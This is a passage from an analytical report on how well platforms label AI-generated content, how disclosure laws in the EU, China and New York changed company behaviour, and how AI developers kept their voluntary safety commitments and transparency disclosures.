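0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%.

The platform has a lot of control over the last three steps. If it made them work every time, the share would rise to 80% even if the AI companies did nothing more.

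### Indicator's three audits

Pinterest did best in the October 2025 audit, labelling 55% of the AI content. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Combining its results with IPTC's analysis shows where most of the failures came from:

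| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI | Meta's files |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's files | Google's files |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI | Meta's images, among others |
| TikTok | About a third | Some files | Meta's images, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's images | Files marked only with C2PA |

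LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company's files. If Indicator posted equal numbers from the three companies, that gap alone explains the 67% result on each platform. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, so it isn't surprising that LinkedIn read C2PA well and overlooked Meta's alternative.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of how companies treated content from their own AI tools. About 35 of Instagram's 105 images would have come from the generator of its owner, Meta. Even if all 15 labels went to those images, Instagram labelled at most 43% of them. YouTube would have labelled all of OpenAI's files, none of Meta's and about half of those made with Google's own tools.

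A third audit, which Indicator published with the human rights organisation WITNESS in August 2026, tested AI companies' public tools for checking whether their systems had made a file. New laws in California and the EU had prompted companies to offer these tools, but seven of the 13 companies examined didn't seem to have one. Only one of the other six tools identified all of its own company's images. A tool failed this test if it missed even one image, so the seven missing tools are the clearer failure.

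### Labels on AI-made misinformation

Indicator's files were harmless. In October 2025, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners sampled six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia to see what happens to content that misleads people. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that AI images or video appeared in 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. More than half of the AI-made misinformation on both platforms concerned health, and some of it featured invented doctors.

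Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label. Science Feedback breaks this down as 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook, 0.9% on YouTube and nothing elsewhere. These figures are probably shares of all the AI-made misinformation in the sample, since they add up to 16.7%. They can't be each platform's own labelling rate, because the overall rate couldn't be higher than the best platform's. If 60% of the posts were on TikTok, for example, TikTok would have labelled about 23% of the posts there. YouTube's own rate was probably also above 0.9%, though still low.

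The overall figure is about half the rate in Indicator's audit from the same month. The gap is roughly what one would expect, since people who spread false claims have little reason to declare AI use and may use tools that add no metadata, even though viewers most need labels on their posts.

### The "Made with AI" label

Platforms can also label too much. Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, and photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which editing a "tiny speck" of a picture with Photoshop's AI tool triggered the label. Former White House photographer Pete Souza was among those who complained, according to The Jerusalem Post.

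If a photo carried metadata from a retouching tool, Meta's systems had given it the same label as an invented scene. On 1 July Meta said it would change the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that Meta would still seem to punish photographers who used Photoshop more than people who used full AI generators. That could easily happen if Adobe's software recorded every small AI edit while some generators recorded nothing.

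By early 2026, Meta had kept the visible label for content created by AI but moved the information about AI-edited content to a menu. This works like a materiality threshold, although it depends on what the metadata records rather than on whether the edit misleads anyone. A small AI edit that changes the meaning of a news photograph could therefore be disclosed only in the menu.

The new wording also tells people less. "Made with AI" was wrong about some pictures, but it made a definite claim. "AI info" could mean almost anything until someone clicks on it, and hardly anyone does. Meta counted more than a trillion views of the label on Instagram during 29 days in October 2024, and just over 60 million clicks or similar actions:

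60 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.006%,

or about one action for every 17,000 views. Some users no doubt understand the label without clicking. Even so, Meta answered the photographers' complaint by making the label vaguer for everyone, including viewers looking at complete fabrications.

### Technical difficulty or low priority

When a file has no metadata, platforms face a real technical problem, because their software has to judge the content itself and will sometimes wrongly label work made without AI. But most of the failures in the March audit don't seem to have had this cause. LinkedIn recognised every file from Google and OpenAI, so other large platforms could presumably have done so too. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and only needed the will. He isn't neutral, since IPTC promotes metadata standards, but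 LinkedIn's results support his claim.

Platforms' dependence on other companies explains more of the missing labels. Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to add C2PA metadata to images and videos from its meta.ai generator, so LinkedIn had no metadata it could read. Meta would have had to do the work, while much of the benefit would have gone to people using other companies' platforms. IPTC recommends that every generator write both C2PA and ordinary photo metadata. If Google, OpenAI and Meta all did this and kept the C2PA part simple, Instagram, LinkedIn and Pinterest could probably recognise nearly all the files from those companies' generators without new software.

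However, this can't explain why Google and Meta failed to label content from their own tools, since each company controls every step from generating that content to labeling it. Teams in a large company can fail to coordinate, but their managers can order them to, so it seems likely that nobody thought labeling was urgent. Hany Farid, a professor at UC Berkeley who co-founded a company that detects deepfakes, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

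Until recently, platforms and creators also lost very little when labels were missing. Trevor Mogg reported for Digital Trends that in 2024 YouTube said only that it would consider future penalties for creators who repeatedly failed to disclose AI use. California's duties for large platforms don't begin until 2027, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). A platform can sell advertising around an unlabelled AI video as easily as around any other. Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels appeared to earn advertising money. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the audit confirmed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an interest in arguing for regulation, but the platforms had had about two years to keep their promises.

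Creators' resistance probably matters more than it first seems. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that AI detection on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube has wrongly flagged people who pride themselves on not using AI, and that some regard the label as a "scarlet letter". A photographer whose work is wrongly labelled notices at once and complains, while a viewer who believes an unlabelled fake usually never finds out. Platforms therefore hear far more about wrong labels than missing ones, which gives them a reason to leave doubtful cases unlabelled.

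Google has also argued against labelling everything. Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* sets out Google's view that a simple AI-or-not label can make it harder for people to judge what to trust. Google still recommends prominent labels where deception could do serious harm. Its position is a reasonable argument for a narrow rule, but it doesn't excuse a platform that fails to add the labels it promised on realistic content.

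### The platforms' reply

Representatives of Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute Indicator's first results. They said AI labelling was unfinished and would improve. Google and LinkedIn didn't respond.

They were partly right. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March 2026 than in October 2025, and Google had begun adding C2PA metadata more consistently. By September Instagram was labelling most of the files in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit, although that audit isn't strictly comparable with Indicator's. If most of the rise is real, Instagram did in six months what it hadn't done in the two years after Clegg's promise, which would again suggest that the delay had more to do with priorities than with technical difficulty.

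The platforms themselves tend to publish totals. TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026), and Meta counted over 330 million labelled items that people viewed on Instagram in those 29 days of 2024. Neither figure shows whether labelling works, because both leave out unlabelled AI content. A platform could estimate how much it misses by posting its own test files every month and publishing the results, at very little cost.

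### Wider detection and labels for whole accounts

In May 2026 YouTube changed how it labels AI videos in two ways (YouTube, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). It now adds the label itself if a creator doesn't say whether a video uses AI and its software detects a significant amount of photorealistic AI content. It also moved the label to directly below long videos and onto the picture in short ones. Previously, according to Quartz (2026), only videos on sensitive subjects such as health or news had a prominent label, and the rest had a note in the description. In October YouTube began labelling AI-generated music as well (Hutchinson, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, 2026).

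Creators who think YouTube's software has made a mistake can correct the disclosure themselves, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or C2PA metadata marks the file as fully AI-generated. So where the metadata is missing, YouTube still relies on creators to be honest, much as it did in 2024.

Instagram started by labeling accounts. In May 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label for people who regularly post AI content. In August it said it would stop recommending accounts built around an AI-generated person unless they adopted an "AI-generated profile" label, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. People who appear as themselves and use AI tools don't need that label. An account label is easier to enforce than a label on every post, because Instagram has to decide only once whether the person is real, but it doesn't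 cover a single fake post from an otherwise ordinary account.

On 2 December 2026 Instagram said it would stop recommending realistic AI posts that lack a label. The rule covers images as well as video and audio, which closes the gap in Meta's earlier policy, and accounts that break it repeatedly can lose recommendations altogether. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label or winning an appeal. Before some users publish, Instagram also warns them that their file contains signs of AI. Facebook announced the same rule, along with an "AI-generated Page" label for accounts that feature an AI-generated person.

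This gives creators a stronger reason to disclose, though how strong depends on detection. Suppose an unlabelled post would get 1,000 views, and viewers' dislike of AI would cost it 100 of them if it carried a label. If Instagram catches the unlabelled post, its creator loses 500 views before adding the label, and the label then costs 10% of the remaining 500. Concealment would therefore cost 550 views if detected, and disclosing is better when the chance of detection is above

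100 ÷ 550 = 18%.

Instagram's chance of detection probably exceeds that threshold for files that still have their metadata. For other files the chance is unknown, and Instagram admits that its systems can't find everything. A slow response would also weaken the rule, since most posts get much of their attention early. If the creator lost only 50 views before adding the label, the total loss would be 145 and the threshold would rise to 69%.

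Instagram and YouTube both promise that a label won't by itself reduce a post's reach. But since August, Snapchat's short-video feed, Spotlight, hasn't recommended videos made entirely with AI. If Snapchat relied on creators to declare such videos, honest creators would lose the most reach. Instagram's rule gives creators more reason to disclose because it penalises concealment, not AI use.

Whether Meta will enforce the rule is uncertain. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, points out that the company has invested heavily in AI and that its platforms are full of realistic AI videos, including some harmful ones it has failed to remove. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram expects the change to produce more labels and concedes that its systems will make mistakes. Wrong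 labels embarrassed photographers in 2024, and a wrong decision can now also reduce their audience, so they will probably complain more loudly. The last time they complained, Meta softened its label within about two months.

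## What changed when disclosure became law

Meta could make its AI label vaguer in 2024 because its promise to label was voluntary. Since September 2025, disclosure laws have taken effect in China, South Korea, India, New York, California and the European Union. Such laws might extend voluntary disclosure by forcing reluctant companies to do what others already do. Or they might replace voluntary disclosure, as the pre-emption model predicts, because companies no longer need to disclose voluntarily to prevent a law.

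### Who must disclose what

| Law and start date | Who must act | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures, 1 September 2025 | AI services, app stores, platforms and users | Metadata in all AI output, and visible labels where it could mislead the public | Set by other laws |
| New York's synthetic performer law, 9 June 2026 | Whoever produces or creates an advertisement | A conspicuous notice that a lifelike performer is synthetic | $1,000, then $5,000 |
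| California's AI Transparency Act, 2 August 2026 | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Make a visible label available, which users can leave off | None for brands that omit the label |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, 2 August 2026 | AI providers and professional users | Machine-readable marking, and visible disclosure of deepfakes and some text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

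South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period for enforcement, and India has required labels on synthetic content since 20 February, according to PPC Land.

China's rules are the broadest. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, explains that platforms must check content for the metadata and label any that carries it. They must also label content that users declare to be AI-generated or that their own software suspects is. Users must declare AI content when they post it. The rules also forbid malicious removal of labels, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the metadata must stay and the service must keep a record for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to existing laws, according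 to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

In EU law, companies that supply AI tools are providers and those who use them professionally are deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the exemptions. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media doesn't have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts does. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a notice that doesn't spoil them. Advertisements seldom qualify for this lighter rule, although one that shows a real car in front of an AI-generated background usually needs no notice. A brand that leaves decisions about AI to the agency it hires isn't responsible for disclosure.

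New York's law covers only invented people. The New York State Senate's *Section 396-B Advertisements* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as one "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", so the law doesn't cover an AI replica of a celebrity. It also exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a human performer, and the newspapers, broadcasters and billboards that carry an advertisement. It applies only to people with "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic, which gives a brand a reason not to ask its agency whether a performer is real.

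### Which promises became duties

The EU now requires AI companies to mark AI output, so their 2023 promise to develop watermarks has partly become law. But the platforms' promise to label AI content that their users post is still largely voluntary in the EU. The European Commission says a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, and merely encourages it to preserve marks and help users recognise AI content. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public health and other public interests. Prominent labels are one possible measure it lists, as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, but they aren't compulsory.

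Newsroom codes and journal policies also remain mostly voluntary, because the AI Act's rule on public-interest text exempts anything published after human review and under editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor approves the text. The European Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review. Most published papers would therefore need no notice under the Act even if AI wrote much of the text, so journals will still have to rely on their own rules.

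The Act goes further than the IAB framework for some ads. If an AI replica of a living actor recommends a perfume with her permission, the Act requires disclosure, but the IAB framework doesn't and New York's law doesn't apply. If the woman is fictional and AI-generated, all three require a notice.

### What companies did as the deadlines approached

PPC Land reports that Google added an AI label setting to five advertising products on 9 July 2026, 24 days before Article 50 applied. Advertisers could use it to declare AI content, and viewers could open a panel called "How this ad was made". Ten days before the deadline, Google also added a declaration field to the programming interface of Display & Video 360, its ad-buying tool. Advertisers can't withdraw a declaration made there. Google holds advertisers responsible for disclosure, not the websites that show their ads, according to its documentation.

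Chinese platforms also acted around the time disclosure became law. Bilibili launched labelling tools in late August 2025, days before China's rules took effect, and Kuaishou and Douyin followed in September, according to Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*.

The companies had long known about these laws. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, so Google's settings arrived in the last month of a two-year notice period. In New York, a senator introduced the synthetic performer bill on 11 May 2023 with the same $1,000 and $5,000 penalties (New York State Senate, *NY S06859*, 2023). The IAB's first framework came a month after the governor signed the law. If the prospect of a law were enough, advertisers and Google would probably have acted sooner, so a fixed date seems to have influenced them more.

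The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that delayed several parts of the AI Act, gave AI companies extra time, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking requirement for generative systems on the market before 2 August, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) explains. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the amendments didn't change the substance of the transparency duties. Deployers still had to disclose deepfakes from August.

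### What signing the EU code gains a company

The EU also published a voluntary code on marking and labelling in June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, roughly half of them small and new companies, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the section for AI providers. Lufthansa, Bulgari and the advertising group Dentsu signed the section for deployers, and Getty Images signed both.

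The duties behind the code apply whether or not a company chooses to sign it. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that a signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign may have to compare its own measures with the code's and answer more requests for information. Regulators may also reduce the fine for a signatory that has carried out its commitments. A company can't pick individual commitments within a section, but it can withdraw its signature later.

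A company that must mark its output anyway therefore gives up little by signing and saves some legal work. The 190 signatures mostly show that companies wanted a predictable way to comply, and are weak evidence of whether they would go beyond the law. Google warned in its announcement that more regulatory complexity could harm European competitiveness, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Meta's change of position is smaller than it looks, because the EU code it refused to sign in 2025 was a different one, covering general-purpose AI models.

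The code may still change what some signatories do. It asks for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Meta's generator didn't seem to add such metadata when Indicator tested it, and in September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues found only ordinary metadata in their Meta AI image. Meta still had until December to comply, so testing its images again after that would be an easy way to check whether signing the code made a difference.

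### China's first year

China has had a broad labelling law the longest, but nobody seems to have measured what share of AI content there carried a label before and after September 2025. Most of the evidence is enforcement totals and researchers' observations.

Chinese authorities removed more than 98,000 accounts for posting AI content without proper labels, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). In May 2026 the internet regulator extended a labelling scheme for short videos from 12 companies to all platforms, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms*. In early June, Qian still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on the large platforms WeChat and Rednote.

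An earlier campaign cleared 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, while Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day. If 1% of those uploads were unlabelled AI videos, there would have been about 78 million in 60 days. Even if everything the campaign cleared had been an unlabelled AI video, the share caught would have been

960,000 ÷ 78 million = 1.2%.

The 1% figure is an assumption, and platforms also remove content outside official campaigns. Rednote says it handled nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts from January to April. Still, a user who leaves off a label probably runs little risk unless the post attracts attention.

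ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, offers a more direct comparison. Its Chinese image and video service Dreamina puts a visible watermark on free users' output but lets paying users go without it. Its overseas service Seedance 2.0, which China's rules don't cover, leaves the watermark off by default. The two products differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the law made ByteDance add a mark it would otherwise have left off, and that ByteDance did little more than the law required.

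### First results in Europe and New York

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test seven weeks after Article 50 began to apply, and platforms labelled 61% of the posts. Of the 17 files, 15 carried a machine-readable sign of AI, even though makers of older tools still had until December to comply. Platforms often missed these signs. TikTok and YouTube, for example, didn't label OpenAI's files, though Instagram and X did. The platforms also stripped most of the original metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own files.

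The law requires marking, which the big AI companies were mostly doing already. It leaves labelling by platforms mainly to voluntary effort, although the gap there is larger. Even if everything were marked, viewers would benefit only if platforms read the marks.

About a third of users' deepfakes in the same audit carried platform labels, but that share doesn't measure compliance with the AI Act. The Act doesn't require anyone to label deepfakes made before August 2026, and the sample could include posts from as far back as August 2023. Some users may also have been posting in a personal rather than professional capacity. To measure compliance, researchers would need to sample new deepfakes from businesses and professional creators.

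No regulator in the EU or New York seems to have announced a fine for a missing AI label by early December 2026. New York's law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by advertisement, placement or day, or who enforces it, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*. The firm expects the attorney general to enforce it.

That uncertainty matters because the fines may be smaller than the cost of complying. At the click rates in the Google campaign and 50 cents a click, a label costs an AI-created advertisement $9,400 per million impressions, or $0.0094 each. If New York counts one violation per advertisement, a first fine costs less than the label once the advertisement has had more than

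1,000 ÷ 0.0094 ≈ 106,000 impressions.

For a repeat offence the figure is about 532,000. Above those numbers, an advertiser who cared only about money would leave the label off even if certain to be caught. If each placement counts separately, the fines could quickly add up to more than the advertiser saves by leaving it off. The EU's maximum fines are much larger. A fine of $1 million would outweigh a $9,400 loss if the chance of receiving it were above about 1%.

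There is little sign so far that companies have retreated to the legal minimum. Instagram's December 2026 rule on unlabelled realistic AI posts also covers private users, whom the AI Act exempts. The IAB kept its framework after the EU deadline and tells advertisers to follow the law where it is stricter. But only four months have passed, and platforms' labelling isn't entirely voluntary because the Digital Services Act gives them a reason to do it.

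### How labelling laws can backfire

A platform that must label suspected AI content will sometimes label human work. Jiemian reports that Chinese platforms have mistaken original paintings, articles and videos for AI work, then limited their reach or removed them. Qian writes that some digital artists now livestream themselves at work to prove they don't use AI, and argues that false accusations encourage people to learn how to evade detection. Appeals could limit the damage, but *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only two of the platforms it studied, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered them for content wrongly labelled as AI.

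The EU avoids some of this by not making platforms responsible under Article 50, but its exemptions leave many AI videos unlabelled, and the labels on others may make those videos seem more credible. Suppose 40 of 100 realistic videos are AI-made and the law puts labels on 20 of them. The AI share among unlabelled videos then falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80), so viewers would be right to trust unlabelled videos somewhat more than before. But if they assume every AI video is labelled, they will find the remaining 20 more convincing, and those may include the ones whose makers most want to deceive.

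Conflicting thresholds could also discourage disclosure. PPC Land reports that South Korea, India and Vietnam, like the EU, don't accept the IAB's exemption for authorised celebrity replicas. An international advertiser can follow the strictest rule everywhere, which would spread disclosure beyond the countries that require it, or prepare different versions of the same advertisement, which would keep disclosure to the legal minimum. The lost clicks make the second option tempting for a large campaign. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the American Association of Advertising Agencies opposed New York's bill partly because of "compliance uncertainty". That complaint is partly justified as long as nobody knows what counts as one violation.

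In the United States, state disclosure laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order called for a uniform national AI policy and for challenges to inconsistent state laws. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force began suing over state AI laws in April 2026, according to PPC Land. Congress hasn't passed a law that overrides the states', so their disclosure laws remain enforceable. If the courts struck some of them down, companies might drop labels they had added only to comply. Any labels they kept would be better evidence of a real norm than labels added before a deadline.

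### Why timing doesn't prove cause

The changes Google made in those 24 days look like a response to the EU deadline, but it had other reasons to act. New York's law had taken effect a month earlier, and India's rules in February. Google was also already working on watermarks and C2PA metadata, which *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) presents as the background to its signature. Some of the changes might have come in 2026 without the AI Act, though probably not all in the same month.

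A better test would compare places with and without a law. Researchers could post identical AI files every month from accounts in France and in Australia, which favours a voluntary approach. The effect of the law would be

(change in France) − (change in Australia).

If the labelling rate rose from 40% to 65% in France and from 40% to 55% in Australia, the general trend would account for 15 points of the French increase and the law for an estimated 10. But platforms often introduce the same system worldwide. If EU law caused part of the increase in Australia too, the comparison would underestimate its effect. Governments elsewhere are also speeding up their own rules in response to the EU's, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI Disclosures Around the World* (2026), so a country without a law may soon have one.

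The EU required new AI tools to mark their output from August 2026 but gave older ones until 2 December, so the two groups can be compared. If small new tools added marks in the autumn and similar older ones waited until December, the law would be the most likely reason. Large companies' tools are less useful here because most already marked their output. Now that the grace period has ended, the comparison depends on files saved during the autumn.

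New York's law would be easier to study because it applies to visible notices in one state. Researchers could collect local advertisements featuring AI-generated people in New York and New Jersey from before and after 9 June 2026, excluding national campaigns that ran in both states. If notices became more common only in New York, even a small and uncertain fine would seem to work. If they stayed rare in both states, advertisers' calculation about lost clicks would be a plausible explanation.

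## What became of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have made promises that are much harder for outsiders to check than whether Instagram has labeled a post, which anyone can see by looking at it. For instance, they have promised to guard their models against theft and to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies made these promises to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and in several agreements in 2026, and no law required most of them at the time.

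### What 16 companies could show for their promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous abilities and flaws) and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

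In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% before discussing the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute it mostly to the vague wording of commitments such as "advancing privacy".

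The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did very differently on different promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 |
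| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments name | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

All 16 companies kept two of the promises, both of which took little effort. The first was to describe what their models can do, which a company that wants customers will do anyway. They met the second by belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government or tested for all the named risks.

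Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. Together, the 16 companies earned eight of the 48 available points, or 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but it doesn't match the companies' individual scores.)

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, which the companies hadn't agreed to publish except under the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and companies have good reasons not to reveal details that could help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all found something they could safely disclose, so the other companies could probably have disclosed more.

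The scores are too generous in other ways. A company got the point for a constructive step even if it also did something that worked against the promise. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The highest average, 92%, was for developing watermarks and provenance metadata, but half of the companies made no image or audio models and most of those got full marks anyway. Without those four indicators, the overall average falls from 16 points out of 30 to 12.3 out of 26:

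(16 − 3.7) ÷ 26 = 47%.

Some companies may also have had few commitments to keep, because the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that never built such a model could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it.

It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. The first group had slightly more time, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its members' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Since nobody had scored the companies before they signed, these gaps may only reflect which companies were already careful. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report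 six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and what they would have done without it.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to explain at what level it would consider severe risks intolerable, how it would test for those risks and how it would keep them below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risks that low. Four more companies joined later.

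METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, compared the published frameworks in December 2025. By then, 12 of the 20 companies had published one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, so the deadline seems to have mattered. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft by the summit. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published it in August 2025.

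The two companies that pioneered safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI, later loosened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that the world might be no safer if one careful developer paused while others continued. In the same revision, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks its models pose.

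Anthropic therefore weakened a promise about what it would do and strengthened one about what it would disclose. Outsiders can check the new promise more easily. Under the old one, Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results, so only it could have said whether it had reached the point where it should stop training. But a risk report helps only if it is accurate and somebody acts on it, whereas the old promise, if kept, would have prevented the risk directly.

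Google published the first safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was meeting them. The commitments called for transparency without saying that it had to come before release, so either position could be defended.

### Why the transparency index fell

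The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

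Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies directly for information. In 2023 the researchers looked for information that was already public, but in 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Academic journals also got more disclosures when they asked authors directly. In 2025 six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, didn't submit a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. The companies that prepared reports scored considerably higher.

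The fall in 2025 exaggerates how much companies' openness declined. The researchers replaced many of the indicators, adding detailed questions about how companies acquire training data, which most prefer to keep quiet about. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The published scores imply that these four averaged about 22. Without them, the average for the other nine would have been

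(13 × 40.7 − 4 × 22) ÷ 9 ≈ 49,

so the newcomers account for about half of the 17-point fall.

Some companies did become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's dropped by 37 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. If harder questions were the only reason, the scores would probably have fallen by more similar amounts. Among the six companies that the index has covered every year, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

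The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. They averaged 78, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, much as buyers of stock images want to know that a picture is legally safe. However, Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it finished in the middle group, which averaged 36. The three leaders may also have fewer secrets worth protecting, since none of them competes to build the most capable model.

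The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can prevent the worst secrecy without making any company especially open.

The index covers many things that no company promised to disclose, such as energy use, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke a commitment. The index and the safety promises both cover testing. Most companies publish many test results for their main models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately explains how much the test questions overlap with the model's training data. A model can do well on questions that were in its training data without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

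The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers what companies disclose about a model after its release. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents covering 13 organisations. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Since 2025, the leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress. Companies report AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for example, but nobody outside them knows how common most other kinds of misuse are.

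Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure. Several of the agreements made in 2026 rely on it.

### Government testing on private terms

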